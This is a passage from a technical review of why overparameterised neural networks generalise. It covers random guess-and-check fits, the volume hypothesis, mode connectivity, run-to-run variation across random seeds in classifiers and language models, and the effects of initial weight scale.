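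Suppose that a target function produces all the labels and that random weights compute this function with probability P. The target fits any training set, so guess-and-check stops when it draws the target, if it has not stopped already. On average, this takes 1/P draws. The only danger is that a bad function fits by luck before then. A function with a true error above ε labels n independent examples correctly with probability at most

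(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn).

With about 1/P draws, the expected number of bad functions that fit before the target appears is at most e^(−εn)/P. The probability that there is at least one can't exceed this expected number. To keep that probability below δ, we need e^(−εn)/P ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)]/n.

For example, let P = 2^(−20), so that the target turns up about once in a million draws. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), the bound is (13.9 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 2%. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, so a network with a billion weights has the same bound as one with a thousand if both compute the target with the same probability.

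This bound depends on the labels, unlike the capacity measures that the random-label experiments ruled out. There are 2^1,000 ways to assign two labels to 1,000 examples, so on average an assignment has probability 2^(−1,000) under random weights, whatever the architecture. Since ln(2^1,000) is 693, the bound for a typical random assignment is at least 69%, which is useless when chance is 50%. The bound can be much lower for the true labels if the architecture makes them unusually likely.

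Wrong labels also raise the bound, because a function that fits them has to combine the pattern with every mistake in the data, and is usually much less likely than the pattern alone. The harder limitation is that P is unknown for a real task such as recognising animals, and the argument does not supply it. The argument shows only that a simplicity bias would be enough for random fits to predict well if the target is simple.

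Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, drop the requirement that some weights compute the target exactly. They start from the distribution of true error over all weight settings before training. Suppose that 1% of the settings have an error of 5% and the other 99% are at chance, with an error of 50%. About 60% of the good settings classify ten training examples correctly, but only 0.1% of the bad ones do, so bad settings make up 14% of those that remain. After 20 examples, they make up less than 0.03%.

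Martinetz and Martinetz prove that the average volume of bad fits shrinks exponentially faster with n than the average volume of all fits. To conclude that bad fits are a small share of all fits for a typical training set, they also need the condition that training sets that more weights can fit don't tend to have a smaller share of bad fits. They don't prove this condition in general, but it held in every experiment where they checked it.

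Their experiments also show that the number of weights can matter little. On two overlapping clusters of points in ten dimensions, networks with 120 and with 1,200 weights had almost the same distribution of error, and with 30 examples about three quarters of the random fits had a test error below 20%. They then sampled a VGG network with 140 million weights on photographs of motorcycles and aeroplanes. With ten training images per class, random fits classified an average of 75% of new images correctly. ResNet18, which has less than a tenth as many weights, did worse. Finding the fits took several million draws for the larger training sets, so these tests can't be extended to much larger ones.

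### Random fits against trained networks

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis that, among weights with zero training error, those that generalise well fill much more of the space than those that don't. If so, gradient descent would succeed mainly because good solutions are so common. They compared networks produced by guess-and-check with networks trained by gradient descent and found similar test errors when both had the same training loss, adjusted for the size of the weights. They concluded that the implicit bias of gradient descent has only a secondary effect.

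In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) trained small ReLU networks to tell apart two interleaved spirals, using 40 points. Networks trained with Adam classified between 71% and 78% of new points correctly. The estimated average accuracy over all weights with the same low training loss, within a fixed range of weight sizes, was between 83% and 87%, so training did worse than a random draw from those weights would have done on average. The networks had only six or eight units per hidden layer, however, and the typical perfect fit to the training points became less accurate on new points as the layers got wider, which Zhang could not explain.

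Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, then found a problem with the comparison by Chiang and colleagues. They trained 2,000 LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, to separate the digits 0 and 7 with 16 examples, and found another 2,000 by guess-and-check. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, the trained networks had an average test accuracy of 83.6% and the guess-and-check networks 82.8%. With standard initial weights, which are smaller, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the guess-and-check networks hardly changed.

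A network with large weights produces large scores, so once it labels every example correctly, its cross-entropy and gradient are almost zero. Training then practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the training images. The scale of the weights does not affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a ReLU layer leaves the labels unchanged. Chiang and colleagues were therefore comparing random fits with networks whose training had ended too early.

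Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted every label, but training still changed their weights. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the networks ended up about as accurate as those trained from ordinary random weights. This is strong evidence that gradient descent adds a useful bias of its own, because each network had the same architecture and fitted the same data before and after gradient descent.

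The two groups also disagreed about how to adjust the loss. The loss of a perfect fit depends on the scale of its weights, so any comparison has to remove that effect. Chiang and colleagues divided the scores by the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein divided them by the steepest slope of the output that they found at any training or test image, which relates more closely to the distance from the decision boundary. Within a fixed band of adjusted loss, random fits improved with width under the first adjustment but got worse under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

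By that measure, wider networks did better after gradient descent, but the accuracy of random fits stayed about the same. The probability that a random draw fits the data didn't change with width either, so the benefit of width in these experiments came from training. Extra layers consistently made random fits worse and either lowered the accuracy of trained networks or left it unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

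These experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They were limited to at most 32 training examples because guess-and-check slows exponentially as examples are added. A random function fits 32 two-class labels about once in 4.3 billion tries.

On the digits 0 and 7, perfect fits picked by chance had an error rate of 17.2%, compared with 3.7% for trained networks and 50% for guessing. These results refute the claim that gradient descent hardly matters, but they don't support the expectation that a perfect fit picked by chance is arbitrary. Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from that of how to make a network that generalises do better, and they offer the simplicity bias as an answer to the first. The figures fit that division, although the second question also matters here, since the random fits had more than four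 times the error rate of the trained networks.

Yang and colleagues found further support for the volume hypothesis in 2026, using larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's group borrowed techniques from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space has a given training loss and test accuracy. In many of their models, the most common test accuracy among weights with low training loss was similar to or better than that of carefully optimised gradient descent. In one example, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

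*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) extends this work to noise that arrives after a network has learned a task, in this case modular arithmetic (predicting remainders after division). After memorising new noisy data, networks sampled from the most common solutions still had a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW fell to about 75%. Accuracy before the noise would not have revealed this advantage. The paper proposes that the sampled networks were more resistant because their weight matrices spread their strength over more directions.

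### Estimating the volumes directly

Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very few examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many. They suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images with ten classes, which guess-and-check could not handle, and restricted each weight to −1 or 1 to make the estimate feasible.

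Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The base network, with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, has 75,958 binary weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings. The Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, estimates g without counting every setting. It takes a random walk through the settings and keeps a running estimate of g for every combination of accuracies.

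1. Propose flipping a few weights, between three and nine in these experiments, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72.

The second rule sends the walk towards combinations that the algorithm currently estimates to be rare, and the third makes the walk less likely to return to those it has just visited. If the estimates were exactly right, the walk would visit all combinations equally often. A combination whose estimate is too low gets extra visits, and each visit raises its estimate. Once the visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces f with its square root to make later corrections smaller, and starts counting visits again.

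Pakman and colleagues ran four or six such walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange settings. The slowest case took 645 hours. They used the results to find the most common test accuracy among settings with zero training error. The number of settings falls steeply on either side of this peak, so a randomly chosen setting with zero training error would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it. For comparison, they trained the same kind of binary-weight network with Adam, using either the full training set or small batches. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the base network.

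| Dataset | Training images | Random fit | Full-batch training | Small-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

On MNIST, the gap between random fits and full-batch training shrinks from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as data accumulate. They also found that perfect fits differ less from one another in accuracy as data increase, which is the opposite of what we would see if those fits were arbitrary.

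The trend is clear between 30 and 300 images but less so beyond that. The experiments also included a deeper network and a wider one, which makes six combinations of network and dataset. From 300 to 600 images, the gap to full-batch training shrank in five combinations and grew in one, while the gap to small-batch training grew in three. In many cases accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

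The accuracy gap in percentage points can shrink even as the ratio of errors grows, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. On MNIST, the random fits of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. With more images, this ratio grew for all three networks on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The data therefore don't show that the advantage of training would vanish with the full 60,000 training images.

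The amount of data can't fully explain the earlier disagreement either, since random solutions still beat trained ones on Zhang's spirals, with only 40 training points. Forty points cover two short curves in a plane much better than they cover the possible images of a digit, so the number of examples may be a poor measure of how far the data restrict the function. The studies also used different criteria for accepting a random solution. Zhang required a low training loss, as did Yang and colleagues, whereas Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, required only zero training error. If the weights have a limited size, a low loss requires confident scores on all the examples, which excludes fits whose decision boundary barely misses a training point. Sampling only low-loss solutions may therefore create some of the preference for large margins that would otherwise have to come from gradient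 descent.

The effect of width is also unsettled. As width increased, typical perfect fits got worse on the spirals and stayed the same in Peleg and Hein's experiments. With binary weights, typical perfect fits improved by one to three points in most cases. Pakman and colleagues attributed the differences from Peleg and Hein's results to the particular networks and datasets.

They also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data, so saying that good solutions fill most of the space partly restates what needs explaining. By contrast, the probability that random weights give a particular function is defined without any test data. They argue that good solutions fill a large volume because the architecture favours simple functions and the target is simple.

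### When most perfect fits predict badly

*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews physicists' models in which the volume hypothesis fails. The simplest is the binary perceptron, a single unit with N weights of −1 or 1 that returns the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. A second binary perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and the first has to reproduce those labels. With fewer than about 1.25N examples, exponentially many weight settings fit them all. Above that number, only the teacher's own weights fit, so any perfect fit predicts without error.

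Below this point, nearly all the perfect fits are isolated. Getting from one to another requires flipping a substantial fraction of the weights, and the settings in between make mistakes. In rare clusters, however, many perfect fits lie close together. Efficient learning algorithms end up in these clusters, where the solutions generalise well. These clusters tend to surround fits with large margins, which tolerate small changes to both the inputs and the weights.

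Zecchina and Perrupato describe an overparameterised two-layer model whose first layer has fixed random weights. With enough units, learning becomes easy because clusters of solutions join into one large connected region, but isolated solutions that predict poorly still exponentially outnumber the good ones. A perfect fit chosen at random would almost certainly predict poorly, so good predictions in this model depend on how the algorithm searches.

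The networks in Pakman and colleagues' experiments also have binary weights, which may have made their random fits look worse. With continuous weights, any fit with a positive margin has neighbours that also fit the data, and random sampling is more likely to land in larger regions of solutions. But binary weights can't explain all of training's advantage, since Peleg and Hein used continuous weights and found that gradient descent still did better.

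## How far random seeds and initialisation change the trained network

In ordinary training, the randomness comes from the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the batches and any random cropping of the images. If we train the same network twice on the same data with different seeds, the weights are almost entirely different, but the overall accuracy is nearly the same. Predictions on individual inputs change more than the accuracy but less than the weights, and they can differ more when the inputs do not resemble the training data.

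### Weights that differ only in their order

The hidden units of a layer have no natural order. If we swap two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the list of weights changes, but the next layer receives the same sums, so the network computes the same function. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, about 10^1166, and nothing in training makes two runs end with the same one.

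Comparing two networks weight by weight can be misleading. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weights into the units are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are both 1. If we swap the units, the incoming weights become −1 and 1, but the network still computes |x|. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both incoming weights 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

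Researchers use this kind of averaging as a test, measuring the loss at points (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B along the straight line between the two networks' weights, θ_A and θ_B. A rise in the loss between the two ends is called a barrier, and networks with no barrier between them are linearly mode connected. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), networks typically aren't linearly mode connected in their raw weights, but often are once researchers account for symmetries such as reordering.

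*Mode Combinability* (2023) summarises earlier work on paths between trained networks. In 2018, two groups connected trained networks by paths made of several straight pieces. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found single straight paths, but only between networks with the same initial weights. Entezari and colleagues then conjectured that networks with different initial weights are also connected this way once their units are in matching order. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth and colleagues presented three algorithms for finding that order and joined large ResNets without any barrier in seconds to minutes.

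Later work has narrowed this result and partly reinterpreted it. *Mode Combinability* points out that the networks were 16 or 32 times wider than usual and used one particular kind of normalisation. Other researchers have since removed the normalisation restriction. Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect thin networks and concluded that reordering is necessary but not the whole explanation.

Weight matching looks for the order of neurons that brings two networks' weights closest together. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) found that the distance between the weights barely shrinks. The method works because it aligns the directions with the largest singular values in each layer's weight matrix, and these directions matter most for what the layer computes.

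*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that earlier evidence supports only a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering of neurons. In the strong form, we could reorder each network's neurons once and then connect any two networks. The paper offers the first evidence for the strong form, and this evidence improves as networks get wider.

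For networks with linear units and invertible weight matrices, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that a continuous, possibly curved path connects any two perfect fits, provided the hidden units of one are reordered where necessary. With two layers, the perfect fits form two separate groups, because the determinant of the first weight matrix can't change sign without passing through zero, where the matrix is not invertible. Swapping two hidden units flips the determinant's sign, which moves the network from one group to the other.

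Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have further symmetries, including rotations like those of the last-layer features. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, 2025) allowed for rotations and other invertible maps as well as reorderings. They found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers, and between GPT-2 language models.

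Much of the difference in weights between two runs is therefore a difference in how the hidden units are numbered. But networks connected by a path without a loss barrier are not necessarily equivalent, because they can have the same average loss over many inputs and make different mistakes.

### Equal accuracy and different mistakes

Two networks can be equally accurate and still classify some images differently. Suppose each is 90% accurate on 1,000 test images, and there are only two classes. The networks agree on every image if they misclassify the same 100, but disagree on 200 if their mistakes do not overlap. Researchers call this disagreement churn, and *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) treats it as a separate quantity from accuracy.

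Accuracy varies a little between seeds. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies of 90.5% and 91.0% were about equally common. The seed alone could therefore account for a half-point gap between two methods.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested whether random seeds that give high test accuracy produce networks that are better in general. He trained a ResNet 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. He then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so a seed that does well on one set of images has almost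 no advantage on another.

The luck comes from individual images that some runs get right and others get wrong. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% another. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. If errors on all the images were independent, test accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured 0.149. Jordan proved that the small excess in variance is an unbiased estimate of the variance between runs in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited new images from the same source. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points. After four epochs it was 0.52 points, so runs do differ in quality when training stops early.

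These figures also give an estimate of how often two fully trained runs disagree. Let ε be the share of runs that misclassify a given image. A standard deviation of 0.145 points over 10,000 images implies that ε(1 − ε) averages about 0.021. Exactly one of two runs is right with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which works out to about 420 of the 10,000 images. Each run makes about 558 mistakes, and two runs share roughly 350 of them. The seed therefore noticeably changes which images a network misclassifies, but barely changes the total number.

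A regularity that Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 helps to explain this. Among the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats. Suppose that there are two classes and that, for some group of images, a share q of runs picks the first class. If a share q of these images belongs to the first class, the average error on the group is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Two runs disagree on these images with the same probability, 2q(1 − q), so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. Our two networks with 90% accuracy would therefore disagree on about 100 of the 1,000 images.

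Each image's error has variance q(1 − q), which is half its average error. If errors are independent across the n test images and all runs have the same true accuracy, the variance of test accuracy is therefore the error rate divided by 2n. With a 10% error rate and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points, all of it due to the finite test set. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in different ways, and it predicted the spread between runs with an R² of 0.996.

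Combining the predictions of networks that disagree can improve accuracy. When Jordan trained networks without data augmentation, single networks averaged 87.5% accuracy, while the combined predictions of many of them reached 91.2%.

Very little randomness is enough to produce these differences. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to as much disagreement as changing every source of randomness in training. Jordan replicated this but found that the effect depends on how long training lasts. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) likewise describes training as highly sensitive to its initial conditions.

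In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a language model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed separately, their variances would add, and the standard deviation with both varying would be about 0.0105. Each estimate rests on only five runs, but they suggest that either source alone can produce most of the variation.

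### A shared path through prediction space

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared predictions during the whole of training, and across architectures as well as seeds. They described each network at each moment by its class probabilities for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 leave nine free numbers per image, so each description is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. They measured the distance between two networks u and v by averaging

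−log Σ_c √(p_u(c) p_v(c))

over the images, where p_u(c) is the probability that u gives to class c. The distance is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it grows as the networks favour different classes.

Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations, which included fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision transformers. The configurations also varied in optimiser, batch size, learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation, and used ten random seeds. Saving each network at about 70 points in training gave 151,407 models. They then looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved the distances between these models. By their measure, three dimensions captured 76% of the structure and 50 captured 98%. For predictions on test images, the figures were 63% and 95%.

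Architecture had the largest effect on the path a network took, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Networks that differed only in their initial weights followed very similar paths. A large ResNet followed much the same path as a small one, but faster. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path when they trained on the true labels. In the weights, by contrast, a few dimensions explained less and less of the variation as Mao and colleagues added more initialisations.

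Some of the similarity in predictions is unavoidable, because nearly all the networks start close to equal probabilities for every class, and those that train well end close to the correct labels. But the networks could have taken many routes between these points, and none took the shortest, along which every image would improve at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks all fit the same easy images first and the same hard images last. They attribute the low dimension to the structure of the data and to the common starting point. A follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that it comes from the task rather than from a lack of flexibility in the networks.

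The map also captures large distances better than small ones. An untrained network is much further from a trained one than two trained networks are from each other, so disagreements on a few hundred images would hardly show. Networks that follow similar paths on the training images can also perform very differently on new ones. The median test error was 39.7% for fully connected networks and 9.6% for large ResNets. Networks with the same architecture tended to make the same kinds of mistakes, which is consistent with Jordan's runs sharing more than half of their mistakes.

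### Inputs unlike the training data

A test set from the same source as the training data can't reveal differences between networks that affect only their predictions on other data. Suppose that every photograph of a ship, in both sets, also shows water. One network might recognise ships by their hulls and another by the water. They would have the same test accuracy but disagree about a ship in dry dock. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, because the data and the training procedure do not determine which of several equally accurate predictors we get. The two-weight least-squares example is a very simple case, because its final weights depend on where training started.

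van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, cite the work of D'Amour and colleagues on training from scratch, and a 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a specific task. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT. Van der Wal and colleagues cite both as evidence that slight changes in random factors can lead to substantially different outcomes.

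Jordan trained 1,000 ResNets on ImageNet with identical settings and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the usual validation images, 0.071 on a newer set meant to come from the same source, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which differs considerably from the training photographs. The variation was also larger on two other sets of images that differed from the training data, and Jordan could not explain why. The effect is clear but modest. Even on ImageNet-Sketch, two networks usually differ by well under a point, although among 50 runs we should expect to find two that differ by more than a point.

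Fine-tuning can produce much larger differences, even on ordinary test data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points. At least some of this variation comes from the training recipe. Mosbach and colleagues suggested in 2020 that it helps to raise the learning rate gradually at the start, train for longer with smaller steps, and use the Adam optimiser's bias correction.

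### Language models trained from different seeds

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so many studies rely on a single run. Van der Wal and colleagues assembled the PolyPythias, a set of 50 runs, to find out how risky that is. The set has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text, but the seed changed both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches.

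At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally similar across seeds, but the individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be on questions with four equally popular options, two such models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Agreement had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000 of 143,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were then all choosing the same wrong default answer.

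In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the loss jumped suddenly during training and the final accuracy was unusually low. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier of this kind. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identified the same two runs by how far their predictions were from those of the others. Statistics of the two runs' weights had become abnormal long before their accuracy fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 steps of a run to predict its final accuracy reliably, which is too late to save much computation.

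Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the ten seeds. At first, all the models give every token about the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each token is. They then diverge until about step 2,000, as they begin to use context, and slowly become more alike again afterwards. The loss falls throughout, so the models get closer to the true distribution of text even while they diverge from each other.

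The larger models converged faster in the last phase. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Models trained from different seeds agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended further apart than they had started. The five seeds include one of the two faulty runs at 410 million parameters, so the figures for that size may understate how much normal runs converge.

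For some abilities, an average over seeds describes none of the models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which performance across seeds forms two separate clusters, one of models that succeed and one of models that fail. Larger models succeed more often. If five of ten models solve a task completely and five never do, the average is 50%, even though the seed determines whether each model succeeds or fails.

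In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced this to specific events in training. They tested whether the PolyPythias could continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in a short sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. The training step at which the ability appeared varied with the seed, and coincided with a sudden change in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier tokens to use. When they copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the change, it recovered most of the ability. On this evidence, many seeds reach the same solution at different times, and a small model may finish training before reaching it.

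The few results for larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the order of the data was fixed, though one benchmark and the models' average predictive loss were fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds at 3 billion parameters. Averaging over many tasks cancels much of the variation in each one, which may partly explain why these scores differ so little. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested grammar with three seeds and found mostly stable results, though the seeds tended to disagree more on constructions the models had learned less well.

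A seed can also have lasting effects that have little to do with accuracy. Suzuki, Ri and Takase could tell which model had written a text even when the models had trained on exactly the same data and, in some cases, differed only in their seed (*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, 2025). *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that random initial weights make a model favour certain tokens, and these preferences remain detectable throughout training. Even a slight preference that rarely changes an answer is enough to identify a model from many outputs.

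### The scale of the initial weights

In all these comparisons, the initial weights come from the same distribution. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, changed the distribution by multiplying the random initial weights by a factor σ_w between 0.1 and 2.5. They averaged test accuracy over ten seeds at each scale and defined initialisation memory as the gap between the best and worst averages.

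In the main experiment, Das and colleagues trained 9-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, with 6,250 runs across 25 scales, five optimisers and five batch sizes. All the optimisers started with the same low learning rate of 0.001, which then decreased gradually. For each run, they tested the version of the network with the lowest loss on validation images.

With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a gap of 26.5 points before rounding. The networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, and extending training to 5,000 epochs left the gap almost unchanged. With the same batch size and learning rate, the gap was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam used no weight decay here, so weight decay can't explain its advantage.

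SGD could also remove the effect of the initial weight scale. A learning rate of 0.01 with a strong penalty on the squared weights reduced the gap to 0.3 points. A well-tuned recipe reduced it to zero, to the nearest tenth of a point, and reached 94.2% accuracy. That recipe combined weight decay with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum and data augmentation, so the result does not isolate the effect of weight decay. In deeper ResNets trained with plain SGD, the gap was slightly smaller, but large initial weights increasingly prevented the networks from fitting the training data.

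Das and colleagues explain these results with a model that has just two weights, a and b, and predicts y as abx. Take x = y = 1, so that any a and b with ab = 1 fit perfectly. If g = 2(ab − 1), one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. The imbalance D = a² − b² then becomes

D(1 − η²g²).

With infinitely small steps, the imbalance D between the two weights never changes. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), the weights end at (1, 1), but from (3, 0) they end near (3.02, 0.33). Both pairs fit the example perfectly, but the second keeps the imbalance it started with. Steps of finite size shrink D at a rate proportional to η², which is very slow when the learning rate η is small. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks D at a rate proportional to ηλ. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so terms that cancel in ordinary gradient descent no longer cancel,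 and D can change at a rate proportional to η.

Summing these effects over all steps gives three measures of how far forgetting has progressed: Ση²/b for SGD, λΣη for weight decay, and Ση for adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Here b is now the batch size, which matters because smaller batches give noisier gradients. The table applies the first measure to the plain SGD runs. It ignores the gradual decrease in the learning rate, as Das and colleagues do in their own estimates, and assumes 300 epochs for every row except the second, which is the 5,000-epoch run.

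| Batch size | Learning rate | Ση²/b | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 470 | 4.5 |

The gap shrinks almost steadily as the measure grows. Training for 5,000 epochs fits this pattern, because it raises the measure only to 0.012. The pattern is similar with weight decay. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, the gap was 17.4 points when λΣη was about 0.9, and below 1 point when it was about 4.7. Das and colleagues present these measures as a way to organise the results, because their proofs cover only simple linear networks.

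They conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the random initial network. Their experiment is weak evidence for ruling out the initial network, because the ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a standard spread over the batch. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 25 leaves its output unchanged, so the initial scale has little effect on which functions the random networks compute. The initial scale changed the prior over functions considerably in the tanh networks that Mingard and colleagues studied.

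In a layer with batch normalisation, the scale of the initial weights mainly affects how much each SGD step changes them relative to their size. If the weights are 25 times as large, their gradient is 1/25 as large, so the relative change is only 1/625 as large. Large initial weights therefore act like a very low learning rate, and training for 17 times as many epochs can't make up for that. This would also explain why larger steps and weight decay help.

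The experiment does not measure the effect of the seed either, because averaging over ten seeds removes most of it. Changing the seed never makes all the initial weights 25 times as large, so the gap of 26.5 points does not mean that an unlucky seed could lower accuracy by that much. A gap of zero also does not mean that all seeds give the same classifier. Jordan's runs used a recipe similar to the tuned one, with the same momentum and weight decay, and still disagreed on hundreds of test images.

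## Whether a preference for simple solutions explains good predictions

The usual explanation of why overparameterised networks predict well is that many functions fit the training data perfectly, training tends to reach the simpler ones, and simple functions predict well on new inputs. Random-label experiments support the first claim, and theorems and measurements support several versions of the second. The third has had much less scrutiny and is hard to assess because researchers mean different things by "simple".

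### Measures of simplicity that disagree

Gradient descent started from zero finds fits with a small norm, random networks with suitable weights favour functions with short descriptions, and early training favours low frequencies. These three properties can rank the same functions in opposite orders.

The norm is a property of the weights rather than of the function they compute. In the two-weight model that predicts abx, the weights (1, 1) and (3.02, 0.33) compute almost the same function, but their squared lengths are 2 and 9.2. The norm also depends on how heavily we penalise each weight. If we penalise all the squared coefficients of a polynomial equally, the penalty is 9 for 3x and 1 for x¹⁰. If we multiply the penalty on the coefficient of xʲ by 2ʲ, it is 18 for 3x and 1,024 for x¹⁰.

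In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson blames equal treatment of all coefficients for a well-known textbook's conclusion that polynomials of intermediate degree are best. A 15th-degree polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher-degree coefficients did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial on three test problems, whatever the amount of data.

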